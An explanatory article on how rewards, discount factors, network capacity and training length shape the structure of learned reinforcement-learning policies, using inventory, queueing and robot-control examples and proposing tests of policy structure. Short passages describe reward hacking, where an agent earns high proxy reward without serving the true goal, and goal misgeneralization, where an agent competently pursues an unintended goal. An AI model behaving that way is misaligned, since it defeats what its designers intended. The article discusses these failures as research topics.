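# How reward design, training budget and function approximation shape the structure of learned reinforcement learning policies

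## What the structure of a policy is and what can change it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to choose to control a system. Engineers use it for games, robots, warehouses and training language models. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network.

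Training optimizes a policy only for a score, but designers usually also want the policy to behave in a particular way. For example, they may want a stock-ordering policy to fill the shelf to a fixed level, or a robot controller to move smoothly. A policy's intended structure is a testable property of this kind that goes beyond a high score. Whether a trained policy has this structure depends on the reward, any extra reward terms that guide learning, the algorithm, the network and the length of training.

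### A shop that reorders stock

QuantEcon's *Inventory Management via Q-Learning*, an online lecture in computational economics, contains an example small enough to solve exactly. A shop sells one product and can store at most 20 units. Each period the manager sees the stock level, which is the state, and decides how many units to order, which is the action. Random demand then arrives, the shop sells what it can, and the order comes in. The reward is the period's profit. Each unit sells for 1 and costs 0.2, and placing an order of any size costs a further 0.8. With stock x, order a and demand d:

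reward = min(x, d) − 0.2a − 0.8 (the last term only if a > 0)

next stock = max(x − d, 0) + a

Later profits count for less. A discount factor γ, here 0.98, multiplies a reward once for every period of delay, so a profit 50 periods away counts for about 36% of its face value. The return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The value function V(x) is the expected return from state x under a given policy, and the action-value function Q(x, a) is the expected return if the shop orders a now and follows the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal, in the definition of Szepesvári (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for MDPs*, if it achieves the highest attainable value in every state. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a problem in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.) The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation:

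V\*(x) = max over a of the expected value of [reward + γV\*(next stock)]

Anyone who knows the demand probabilities can solve this by repeated substitution. QuantEcon's program starts with a value of zero everywhere, applies the right-hand side repeatedly, and stops after 623 rounds, when no value changes by more than a millionth. Under the resulting policy, the shop places a large order when stock falls to a low level, then orders nothing while demand runs the stock down. It does this because a large order spreads the fixed charge of 0.8 over many units.

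### How an algorithm learns a policy

A real manager does not know the demand probabilities and has to learn from experience. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) sorts the main algorithms by what they learn. Value-based methods estimate how much each action is worth and take the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) together with a value estimate (the critic), which makes the policy's updates less noisy.

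Q-learning, the value-based method in the shop example, keeps a table with one entry for every feasible pair of stock level and order, 231 in all. After each period it moves a single entry part of the way towards a new target:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α[reward + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)]

Here x′ is the next stock level, the maximum runs over the orders a′ possible at that level, and α is a step size. If the manager keeps trying every pair of stock level and order, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the table converges to the optimal values.

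A table cannot hold an entry for every possible camera image, so in large problems a neural network replaces it as a function approximator. Updating a table changes one entry, whereas updating a network's parameters shifts its estimates for many states at once. This lets the agent act sensibly in states it has never encountered, but the convergence guarantee no longer holds. Murphy notes that Q-learning with approximation may diverge, while policy-gradient methods still provably reach a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves) for many common classes of policy. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, warns that these algorithms can also settle on a suboptimal policy "without diagnostic indication", because the training curves flatten just as they would for a good one.

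### Four kinds of structure

The most visible kind of structure is the form of the map from states to actions. In the shop it is a threshold, which shows up in a plot of the order against the stock level. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) notes that inventory theory often establishes that the optimal order shrinks as the stock position grows, even where it cannot give the full solution. The networks in that paper received only the sales history that a real firm would have, and the learned policies still reproduced many of the known properties. By contrast, *DeepStock* (2026), on an inventory system in use at the retailer Alibaba, reports that off-the-shelf deep reinforcement learning leads to orders that are difficult to interpret. The algorithm may explain part of the difference. Maggiar and colleagues compute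 gradients directly through a simulation of the inventory, which turns the problem into something close to ordinary supervised learning, while the usual approach treats stock control as a generic decision problem.

Behaviour can also be organised in time. A robot leaving a building might choose the forces on its joints at every instant, or it might run one skill to reach the stairs and another to descend to the first floor. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, compare such extended skills, or options, to the subroutines of a computer program. Primitive actions, such as the joint forces, can always represent an optimal policy on their own, so maximising return will not necessarily produce options. The arguments for options are that they speed up learning, can be reused in other tasks and let people follow what the robot is doing.

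Two networks may choose the same actions but compute them differently. One might have stored a reaction to each familiar situation, while the other might work out the consequences of several moves before choosing. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, although nobody had given the agent a model of the game. They located concepts relevant to planning in the network's internal activity and traced how plans form there. They then altered those plans and checked that the agent's behaviour changed, because a network can contain information that has no effect on what the agent does.

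The last kind is the goal that a policy pursues in situations unlike those of its training. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that had learned to follow an expert's path kept following when an "anti-expert" took the expert's place. It moved as skilfully as before, despite receiving negative rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from capability misgeneralization, in which the policy becomes incompetent in the new setting. In training, the expert always took the right path, so no score from training could have shown whether the agent had learned to follow the expert or to take the right path.

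### Where the intended structure can be lost

**The reward may have a different optimal policy.** Suppose the shop's accounts leave out the fixed charge for ordering. Large orders then have no advantage, so once the shelf holds enough, the best policy is to replace what was sold with small, frequent orders. Better training brings the agent closer to this unwanted policy. The discount factor can also change which policies are optimal. Murphy's example is a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 for leaving at one end. With γ = 0.9, a step from the middle cell towards the reward is worth 0.9 and a step away from it about 0.73. With γ = 1, both are worth 1 because the agent can always turn round later, so the direct route no longer has an advantage. When several policies are optimal, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns.

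The true reward is the measure the designer cares about. In practice, the agent often trains on a substitute, called the proxy reward, perhaps because the true reward is hard to write down or observe.

Reward hacking means obtaining high proxy reward without serving the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it more precisely as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving.

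Few proxy rewards guarantee that raising the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such proxies unhackable. They are rare because expected return is a linear function of how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. When two linear functions rank policies differently, some change of policy will nearly always raise one and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. However, the theorem concerns pairs of rewards, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) rightly objects that hackability doesn't determine whether the policy that training produces performs well or badly.

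**The network may be unable to represent the intended policy.** A policy that sets order size as a linear function of stock cannot jump from a large order to none. If two places in a maze look identical but call for different turns, a network that has no memory and receives only the current image must treat them alike, however long it trains. A fixed set of skills can also exclude the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues mention a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, which the robot would have to push and jiggle.

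The problem is subtler in value-based methods, because the network represents values and the policy comes from comparing them. If every value is wrong by at most ε, acting on those values can reduce the return by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ). The shop's optimal values lie between about 13 and 18, and at γ = 0.98 the bound permits a loss of 9.8 from an error of only 0.1. That is the worst case, and most errors do far less harm. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025) points out that, conversely, a class of networks may contain no accurate value function but still contain one that leads to the optimal policy. The accuracy of the values is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the policy has the right form.

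**Training may stop before it reaches the optimal policy, or converge to a different one.** QuantEcon's shop example isolates the effect of training length, because the reward is correct and a table can represent any policy. The learned policy is poor after 10,000 steps and still noticeably different from the optimum after a million. Only the snapshot at five million steps closely resembles the optimal pattern of large orders and long pauses. With neural networks, even a very long run may end at a policy that isn't optimal. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026), practitioners most often see training converge to a local optimum.

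Learning may also pass through a series of distinct policies on the way. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese lay in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere at all in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only in the third phase did it go straight to the cheese. Their theory explains the order by a trade-off between simplicity and regret, the shortfall from the best attainable return. For an idealised Bayesian learner with n episodes of data, the favoured policies are roughly those with the smallest value of

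n × regret + λ log n

where λ measures the complexity of the policy. When n is small, a simple policy can win in spite of its regret. As n grows the first term outruns the second and a more complex policy takes over. How closely ordinary gradient training follows this idealised learner is an open question, but the grid experiment showed the predicted pattern, with regret falling sharply as estimated complexity rose.

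If the cheese had always been in the corner, going to the corner and going to the cheese would have earned the same reward, so the reward would not have favored either one, however long training continued. An agent shows goal misgeneralization, a term from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), when it acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one the designer meant the training reward to teach. This can happen even when every reward during training was correct.

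### How the design choices interact

The reward function and the discount factor determine which policies are optimal. Shaping terms, which are extra rewards that guide learning, can also change which policies are optimal, unless they have a special form that affects only the course of training. The network limits which policies the agent can represent and makes some of them easier to learn than others. The algorithm, the exploration method and the training budget determine which of the representable policies the agent ends up with.

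The learning algorithm can affect the structure of a policy even when the task is fixed. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate from the next one, with Monte Carlo learning, which waits for the complete return of an episode. Drawing an arrow from each state to the state the policy leads to next gives a graph. With both methods, this graph contains attractors, where paths end up, and basins, the sets of states whose paths lead to them. The overall organisation was noticeably weaker under Monte Carlo learning. Changing the selection of practice goals mainly shifted where structure formed.

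Because the choices interact, a remedy that works on one task may do nothing on another. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports experiments in which an agent must keep track of a hidden state, such as whether a count is odd or even (parity) or its remainder after division by three. The agent's network, a GRU, has memory and mastered the tasks when trained on the correct answers, so it could represent the solution. When trained by reward with A2C, a basic actor-critic algorithm, it stayed at chance, and a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's memory, could not recover the hidden state. With five times the budget, reward and probe accuracy rose together on the remainder task, so the earlier failure there was due to too little training, but both stayed at chance on parity. A different algorithm, PPO, rose above chance sooner at a fixed budget, but on a harder counter it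 reached only 0.31 of the level of a reference network that had received the hidden state as an additional training signal.

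## Stating the intended structure as a property that can be tested

The wish that a policy should "order sensibly" gives a designer nothing to measure. The statement "the order never rises when the stock rises" does, because a program can feed the policy one stock level after another and compare the orders. A usable test also needs a set of states to check, a tolerance for small errors, and a reason to believe that the best policy would pass. For many problems of stock, queues and maintenance that reason is a mathematical proof of what the optimal policy looks like, which makes them a good place to learn how to test. (The goal that a policy pursues needs a different kind of test, built on situations where two goals lead to different behaviour.)

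### Threshold, monotone and base-stock policies

In a monotone policy, the action moves in only one direction as the state increases, although it may stay the same. Krishnamurthy (2015) points out in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* that a monotone policy with just two actions has to be a threshold policy, which uses one action below some state x\* and the other from x\* upwards. For example, the owner of a machine might keep running it while wear is below a certain level and replace it once wear reaches that level.

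With 21 states and two actions, there are 2²¹ possible policies, about 2.1 million, but only 22 are threshold policies, meaning that they switch at most once, from the first action to the second. A policy would therefore almost never pass a test for this structure by chance. *Reinforcement Learning algorithms for regret minimization in structured Markov Decision Processes* (Prabuchandran, Bodas and Tulabandhula, 2016) uses the small number of structured policies to speed up learning, by searching only among policies of the right form.

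A base-stock policy, also called an order-up-to policy, raises the stock to a fixed level S whenever it is lower and otherwise orders nothing:

order = max(S − x, 0)

The order falls with slope −1 as the stock x rises, reaches zero at x = S, and stays at zero for higher stock. The shape and the value of S need separate tests, since a policy can have the right shape but a bad value of S.

### Why optimal policies take these forms

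Suppose a shop pays no fixed charge for ordering and receives its orders at once. Let y be the stock after ordering, and let G(y) be the expected present and future profit from having y units, less their purchase cost cy. A shop that starts with x units has already paid for them, so its expected return is G(y) + cx. Since cx doesn't depend on the order, the shop should choose the y ≥ x that maximises G(y). If G is concave, each additional unit adds no more than the one before, and G rises to a maximum at some level S and then falls. The shop should therefore order up to S if it starts below S, and order nothing if it starts above S, because any order would then lower G(y). Papers that minimise costs make the same argument using convexity.

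Monotone policies follow from a more general condition on the action-value function. Q is supermodular if moving up to the next action gains at least as much in a higher state as in a lower one:

Q(x + 1, a + 1) − Q(x + 1, a) ≥ Q(x, a + 1) − Q(x, a)

If a higher action is worth taking in state x, it is then also worth taking in x + 1, so the best action never falls as the state rises. With the inequality reversed, Q is submodular and the best action never rises. In the shop example, Q is submodular because G is concave. Both cases follow from Topkis's monotonicity theorem. Krishnamurthy proves it for costs, where the two cases swap.

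Nobody knows Q in advance, so a proof has to derive the condition from the model. Krishnamurthy gives four conditions for an increasing policy, restated here in terms of rewards: (1) rewards rise with the state; (2) a higher state makes high next states more likely; (3) the immediate gain from a higher action grows with the state; and (4) that action's effect on the chance of reaching high states also grows with the state. *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process* (2022) reaches the same conclusion under a relaxed version of the last two.

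Roy, Karandikar and colleagues (2018), in *A Structure-aware Online Learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, give a short proof for a model that fits a queue where customers can be turned away. Accepting a customer earns r and lengthens the queue from i to i + 1, so refusing is best when V(i) − V(i + 1), the value lost through the longer queue, is at least r. They show that this loss never shrinks as the queue grows, so if refusing is best at one queue length, it is also best at every longer one.

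A property proved for one model may fail in a slightly different one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) notes that substantial fixed ordering costs lead to (s, S) policies, in which the shop waits until stock has fallen to s and then orders up to S. The order quantity therefore jumps from zero to S − s when stock reaches s. This behaviour is correct, but the policy would fail a test that allows the order to change by at most one unit for each unit change in stock.

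*Stochastic Leadtimes and Order Crossover* (2026) considers deliveries that take a random time and may overtake each other. For delivery times with a range of two, it proves that an extra unit of stock reduces the next order at least as much as an extra unit still on its way. At a range of three, the exactly computed optimal policies violated this inequality for the most recent order in 29 of 90 instances. The violations were always by one unit, in states that together accounted for at most 0.64% of the time. A learned policy that exactly matched one of the violating optimal policies would therefore have failed a test based on the inequality.

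The reverse mistake is also possible, because the standard conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Krishnamurthy describes a problem of sending video packets over a wireless channel in which the optimal policy is a threshold policy even though the conditions do not hold.

### Working out the base-stock level

Suppose a shop buys a product for 6 and sells it for 10. Holding an unsold unit for a period costs 1, and each customer who finds the shelf empty costs a further 2 in lost goodwill. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, orders arrive immediately, and later profits are not discounted (γ = 1).

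Being one unit short costs the lost margin plus the penalty, 10 − 6 + 2 = 6. This is the underage cost. Being one unit over costs only the holding charge of 1, the overage cost, because the shop can sell the unit later and buy one fewer. Raising the order-up-to level by one unit therefore saves 6 if demand exceeds the level and costs 1 if it doesn't. If F(y) is the probability that demand is at most y, the two effects balance when 6[1 − F(y)] = F(y), which gives

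F(S) = 6 / (6 + 1) = 6/7 ≈ 0.857

The fraction 6/7 is the critical ratio. For demand spread evenly over 0 to 100, S is 85.7, or about 86. A shop with 30 units should order 56, and a shop with 90 should order none.

The level depends heavily on the assumptions. If unsold units spoiled at the end of each period, each would cost 7 instead of 1, and the level would drop to about 46. Discounting matters much less here, since the level would be about 84 with γ = 0.98. A designer has to compute the reference answer for the same model the agent trains on, or a correct policy will look wrong.

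### Testing policies trained on past demand

The most thorough comparison of learned policies with this theory is the Amazon study by Maggiar and colleagues. They simulated 40,000 products with different prices, costs and demand patterns, and gave each product a single demand history. They trained one network to order for all of them. The network received each product's price, costs, current stock and last 32 demands, but not the distribution that generated the demand.

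In the simplest setting, where orders arrive immediately, the optimal policy is a base-stock rule whose level is set by the critical ratio. On 100,000 new products, the learned policy earned 0.41% less than a base-stock rule computed from the true demand distributions. It exactly matched a rule that used the correct formula but estimated demand from the same 32 observations.

To examine the shape, Maggiar and colleagues fixed the product and the date, varied the stock and recorded the orders. The plots of orders against stock were near-perfect lines of slope −1. Training on as few as three products produced an order-up-to shape, although the resulting policy was not good. The learned level, which is the order placed at zero stock, was further from the optimum for products with volatile demand. The shape was evidently much easier to learn than the level, so a policy that passes only a test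 of shape may still be poor.

The problem becomes much harder when deliveries take several periods and customers who find the shelf empty do not come back. No simple formula gives the optimal order. The study therefore used two rules of thumb as benchmarks. The plain base-stock rule looks only at the total of stock on hand and on order. The vector base-stock rule also sets ceilings on the orders placed in the last period, the last two periods and so on, and orders the largest amount that respects every ceiling. Both rules had the true demand distributions, but the learned policies still beat them, by more as the lead time (the delay before delivery) grew:

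| Lead time in periods | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over vector base-stock | 0.29% | 0.91% | 1.59% | 2.19% | 3.00% | 3.79% |
| Gain over plain base-stock | 0.79% | 1.71% | 2.66% | 3.53% | 4.61% | 5.68% |

These gains do not show how close the policies came to the optimum, which nobody computed for these cases. But theory does supply properties of the optimal policy. An extra unit anywhere, on the shelf or on its way, should reduce the order by between zero and one unit, and units ordered recently should reduce it at least as much as older ones. (In the model with overtaking deliveries the ranking runs the other way, which is another reason to check the proof before borrowing a test.)

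The learned policies broke these rules. For a lead time of two periods, Maggiar and colleagues drew contour maps of the order against the stock on hand and the stock arriving next. The general shape was right, but in some regions the order rose as stock rose. The states that the policy visited during testing clustered in one part of the map, and the researchers attribute the violations partly to the lack of training elsewhere. Violations were more frequent for a lead time of five, in a slice of the map that the policy would rarely visit. The study shows the violations in plots but does not count them.

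In a separate experiment, the shop could also return unwanted stock to the supplier. The optimal policy then has a second stock level, and the shop should return any units above it. A shop that starts with little stock never needs to return any, so the researchers started training runs with stock of up to 20 times the mean demand. The network learned both levels, even though returns were useful only in the first period of each run. This suggests that what a policy learns about unusual states depends a good deal on whether training ever starts in them.

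### Why the return does not show the fault

A mistake costs an agent something only in the states where it makes it. For a policy π, the expected shortfall from the optimal return is

1/(1 − γ) × the sum over states x of d(x) [V\*(x) − Q\*(x, π(x))]

where d(x) is the share of time that the policy spends in state x, with later periods discounted. The bracket is the loss from taking the policy's action once and acting optimally afterwards. If d(x) is zero, the policy can do anything at all in x and its return will not change.

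In the worked example above, a learned policy might order up to 84 instead of 86, order nothing when stock is between 84 and 150 units, and order 60 units every period when stock is above 150. The lower order-up-to level costs about 0.10 per period out of an expected profit of 157. The rule above 150 is absurd but costs nothing, because a shop that starts with an empty shelf never has more than 150 units. But if the shop takes over a closing branch and has 200 units, its stock will grow by 10 units a period on average, because it orders 60 and average demand is 50. The more the stock grows, the less likely the shop is to get back to the normal range.

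Maggiar and colleagues retrained the lead-time policies with a penalty for breaking the proven rules. The contour maps became much closer to the theory, but average reward changed by between −0.26% and +0.07%, too little to show which policies had broken the rules.

Then they trained policies on 42 weeks of sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain and tested them on the following years, which included Christmas peaks and the earthquake of April 2016. For each size of training set, they trained 200 policies on different samples. With samples of 1,000 products and no penalty, the median policy earned an average reward of 2,198, but the mean was about −735,000 because a few policies failed so badly. In one of them, the surge in demand after the earthquake pushed stock beyond the range covered in training. Its orders there were essentially noise, and it kept buying although it already had far too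 much stock. With samples of 10,000 products, the mean was 2,232, close to the median of 2,240, so more varied training data removed most of the risk of such extreme failures.

### Other comparisons with known solutions

Several other studies compare learned policies with known solutions, but few test states that the policy doesn't normally visit. *Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (2021) uses a single retailer whose customers wait for late deliveries, which makes a base-stock rule with a level of 27 optimal. The paper reports that two quite different algorithms, SAC (a standard actor-critic method) and PARL (which chooses each order by solving an integer program), matched this rule 99.9% of the time across the inventory states observed in testing. This is strong evidence that the policies follow the rule in ordinary operation, but they might behave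 differently in other states.

*ORL* (2019) studied a problem with a lead time of five periods, whose optimal policy could not be computed. The learned policy takes ten inputs, too many to plot, so the researchers fixed eight and plotted the order against the other two, the stock due in three periods and the stock due in four. During training, the policy learned to order less when stock was higher, as expected, "along most directions". The final policy beat its benchmark, but exceptions to this pattern remained, and faults of this sort later caused trouble in the grocery experiment.

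*Empirical Evaluation of Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Service Control* (Walton and Nicolosi, 2026) compares three algorithms trained to choose among five server speeds in a queueing problem. Faster service shortens the queue but uses more energy. The optimal policy, computed by dynamic programming, switches to higher speeds at fixed queue lengths. All three algorithms reached a near-optimal average reward of about −6.32. The paper compares them on reward, learning speed and excess queue length, but these measures do not establish whether the learned speeds rise with the queue. Listing the chosen speed for each queue length would show whether they do. Some of the networks also received the previous queue length as an input, which in this model does not help predict the future once the current length is known. A second test would therefore be to check whether the chosen speed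 changes with the previous length when the current length is held fixed.

*Finding Optimal Policy for Queueing Models* (2022) describes another test case, a single server with several queues. A designer can compute the optimal rule from each queue's service time and holding cost, without solving a large problem.

Maintenance studies often have only an engineering rule for comparison. One baseline in *Managing engineering systems with large state and action spaces* (2018) replaces every component whose damage is severe or worse. The researchers chose the best rule of that type, but it is not necessarily the best of all policies. A learned policy that departs from such a rule and costs less is an improvement, so the rule is useful as a minimum score but shouldn't serve as a test of structure.

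### A procedure for testing a policy

1. Solve a small instance exactly. Reduce the number of products, the lead time or the storage capacity until dynamic programming can handle the problem, then train the same algorithm and network on that version. Compare actions as well as scores. If several actions are equally good in a state, accept any of them, since Topkis's theorem guarantees monotonicity only for the smallest and the largest of the best actions. Also run the property test on the exact solution, because if the optimal policy fails, the test is wrong.

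2. Plot slices of the full-sized policy. Fix all inputs but one or two, vary those well beyond their usual range, and repeat the plot for different fixed values. It is tempting to look only near the thresholds. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, shows that for a policy with regular structure, the boundaries between actions are enough to reconstruct the whole policy from queries. But that shortcut assumes the structure that the designer is trying to establish. The fictitious shop that bought 60 units whenever it had more than 150 would look perfect around its threshold of 84.

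3. Count violations separately on visited and unvisited states. For a monotone ordering policy, take neighbouring stock levels and count the pairs in which the order rises by more than a small tolerance. Do this once for states recorded while the policy runs, weighted by how often they occur, and once for states drawn evenly from the whole range that the system could physically reach. Record the size of the violations too, since an order that is one unit too large matters far less than one that grows without limit. Violations on visited states mean that the policy lacks the structure in ordinary use. If they occur only on unvisited states, the policy may be fine until demand shifts, and the next check is to start it in those states and see whether it returns to normal.

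4. Repeat the training with different random seeds and, where possible, different samples of data. Five seeds, the number Walton and Nicolosi used, are enough to show typical behaviour but can easily miss a rare failure. If 2% of training runs produce a policy that buys without limit, five runs will all look healthy about 90% of the time. With 200 runs, the chance of missing the problem falls below 2%.

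## Choosing a reward by working out which policy is optimal under it

A designer can often predict the form of a policy from the reward, before any training. In the shop example, the fixed charge for ordering makes large, infrequent orders optimal. If the reward for a robot or other machine doesn't penalize effort, the best controller usually pushes as hard as it can in one direction or the other. Adding a penalty may lead the best controller to coast for part of the time or use intermediate amounts of force, depending on how the penalty grows with force.

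### How the cost of an action determines its optimal size

Suppose the state s of a machine changes at the rate

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

Here f(s) is how the state changes without any action, such as when gravity pulls on a pendulum, and g(s) is how strongly the action a moves the state. Engineers call such dynamics control-affine, because doubling the action doubles its effect. The action lies between −1 and 1, and the reward per unit of time is r(s) − c(a), where c is the penalty for acting.

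Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, work out the optimal action for three different costs, using a standard tool of control theory. They first write down the Hamiltonian:

H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a)

The vector p, the costate, measures how much future reward a small increase in each state variable would bring. H therefore adds the reward earned now to the value of the change in state that the action causes. Pontryagin's maximum principle is a theorem that, on an optimal path, the action at every instant maximises H. Since r(s) and p·f(s) do not depend on the action, only two terms matter:

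maximise ka − c(a), where k = p·g(s)

The coefficient k is the future benefit of pushing, per unit of push. The three costs lead to three forms of policy:

- **No cost.** The expression ka is a straight line, so its maximum is at one end. The best action is 1 when k is positive and −1 when k is negative. This is a bang-bang policy.
- **Absolute cost, c = |a|.** Each unit of push costs 1, so pushing pays only if |k| is above 1, and then a full push is best. Otherwise the best action is 0. This is a bang-off-bang policy.
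- **Quadratic cost, c = a².** The slope of ka − a² is k − 2a, which is zero at a = k/2. The best action grows in proportion to k until it reaches the limit at |k| = 2.

| Coefficient k | No cost | Absolute cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a real problem, k would change with the cost, because p depends on everything that happens later. This does not affect the form of the policy, but the weight of the cost does. With c = wa², the best action is k/(2w), so the policy is graded only where |k| is below 2w. At w = 0.1 and k = 0.6, the formula gives 3, so the machine pushes at its limit of 1, as it would with no cost on effort.

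The principle does not determine the action when k stays exactly at a switching value for some time, for example at 0 when there is no cost. The optimal action may then lie between the extremes. The derivation also assumes continuous time, whereas a digital controller acts at intervals. Seyde and colleagues found that the intervals in their tasks were short enough for the theory to be a good guide.

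### Trained agents often push to the limits

Control theorists had shown by the 1960s that bang-bang policies are optimal for many problems of reaching a target in the least time. Reinforcement learning practitioners later noticed that their agents behaved in the same way, even when the agents could choose any action between the extremes. Seyde and colleagues linked the two observations and tested how widespread the behaviour is on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart or making a four-legged robot run. Six of the eight have no action cost in the reward.

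The researchers trained agents with PPO, SAC, MPO (another off-policy method) and DreamerV2, which learns a model of its environment from images. The last layer of such a policy network, its head, normally outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian (bell curve), and the agent samples its action from that distribution. The researchers replaced this head with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum of each action. The restricted agents generally scored about as well as the originals. One exception was the cart-pole task with a penalty on actions, where the restricted agent swung the pole up and balanced it but was still penalized for full-strength pushes because it couldn't make smaller ones.

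The ordinary agents could have earned equal scores without using the extremes, so the researchers also recorded the actions of the Gaussian MPO policies over 1,000 steps and sorted them into 11 bins. In the finger-spinning, walking and four-legged running tasks, the actions were concentrated in the outermost bins. On the cart-pole, the agent used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to balance it.

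The high scores might also have come from exploration, since an agent that always takes extreme actions explores more widely, which could make up for a crude final policy. To rule this out, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to imitate a finished Gaussian policy, so the students did not have to explore. Students that had to round the teacher's actions to the extremes did about as well as Gaussian students on every task except Humanoid.

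The pendulum problem allowed the closest comparison with theory because it is small enough to solve by value iteration, the method of repeated substitution used for the shop. The researchers mapped the optimal action for every angle and speed under each of the three costs and compared the learned policies with these maps. The Gaussian head could represent the optimal policy in all three cases. Under the absolute cost, the head that matched the optimum could output only −1, 0 or 1, and it learned much more slowly than the Gaussian head because it output 0 so often that it explored poorly.

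Later results show that the choice of algorithm also affects how often a policy saturates. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how often two algorithms produced actions above 95% of the limit. In a maze with a humanoid body, the figures were 0.7% and 92.3%, but in the hardest maze with a four-legged body they were 60.7% and 35.5%. Some algorithms, including SAC, also add a bonus for random actions, so the agent doesn't maximise exactly the reward the designer wrote.

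A good bang-bang policy has to switch between the action limits at the right times, as well as reach them. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026), on a task whose solution is bang-bang, the largest 5% of ordinary SAC's actions were already above about 0.97, even though SAC passes its actions through a function that flattens out near the limits. The difficult part was learning when to switch direction. In a small test problem, an extra push towards the limits produced more extreme actions but a lower return.

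### Penalties for effort and jerky movement

An action penalty that makes the optimal policy gentler can also prevent the agent from finding that policy. Seyde and colleagues modified three tasks so that the agent earned nothing until it performed fairly well, then added a quadratic action penalty. The Gaussian agents found no reward early on, so moving only brought penalties, and they learned to stay still and ended with a return of zero. The bang-bang agents could only take extreme actions, so they couldn't reduce their effort, and they went on to solve the tasks.

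In tasks with more frequent rewards, the researchers penalised a walker and a four-legged runner for large actions and for large changes between successive actions. As intended, the movements became smaller and smoother. But the runner scored lower on the original reward, and the new gaits worked only slightly better with faulty sensors.

A penalty on changes in the action makes the reward depend on the previous action, so the state must include that action for the problem to remain an MDP. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds several past actions to the state so that it can penalise the first, second and third differences of the action. The third difference corresponds to jerk, a sudden change in acceleration, which stresses machinery.

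*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) replaces the smoothness penalty in the reward with one in the loss function that training minimises. The new penalty is based on how strongly the action responds to small changes in the state. The paper points out that designers keep a smoothness term in the reward small to protect the main task, and that the agent must discover the term's effect through noisy trial and error. On a hard task, the term may have no visible influence. With an ordinary network, the new penalty made each round of training about 1.5 times slower.

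Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also put the penalty in the loss, but increase its weight steadily from zero during training. Over five tasks and two algorithms, their measure of rapid oscillation fell by 63.2% on average, while returns held up. Their comparison with constant penalties bears directly on the exploration problem. For SAC on a four-legged body called Ant, the results were:

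| Penalty | Return | Oscillation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.29 |
| Half the final weight throughout | 3,129 | 0.53 |
| The final weight throughout | 2,572 | 0.29 |
| Rising from zero to the final weight | 4,251 | 0.56 |

The rising penalty gave a higher return than both constant ones in five of six such comparisons. It didn't give the smoothest motion on Ant, so the designer still has to decide how to weigh smoothness against return. Moving the penalty into the loss doesn't avoid this decision, because training then optimises a mixture of the two.

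### Whether energy costs produce recognisable gaits

An energy penalty can lead a legged robot to walk or trot without any instruction about its footfalls, but in the main experiments this has also depended on other parts of the design. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) made the idea prominent. Its reward combined a term for matching a target speed, a penalty on the power used by the motors, and a bonus for staying upright. Separate policies learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5. Without the energy penalty, the robots tapped their feet rapidly in a way that would have damaged real motors. Even with it, all ten training runs on perfectly flat ground produced tilted, unstable gaits, and the regular gaits appeared only when the researchers trained on slightly uneven terrain.

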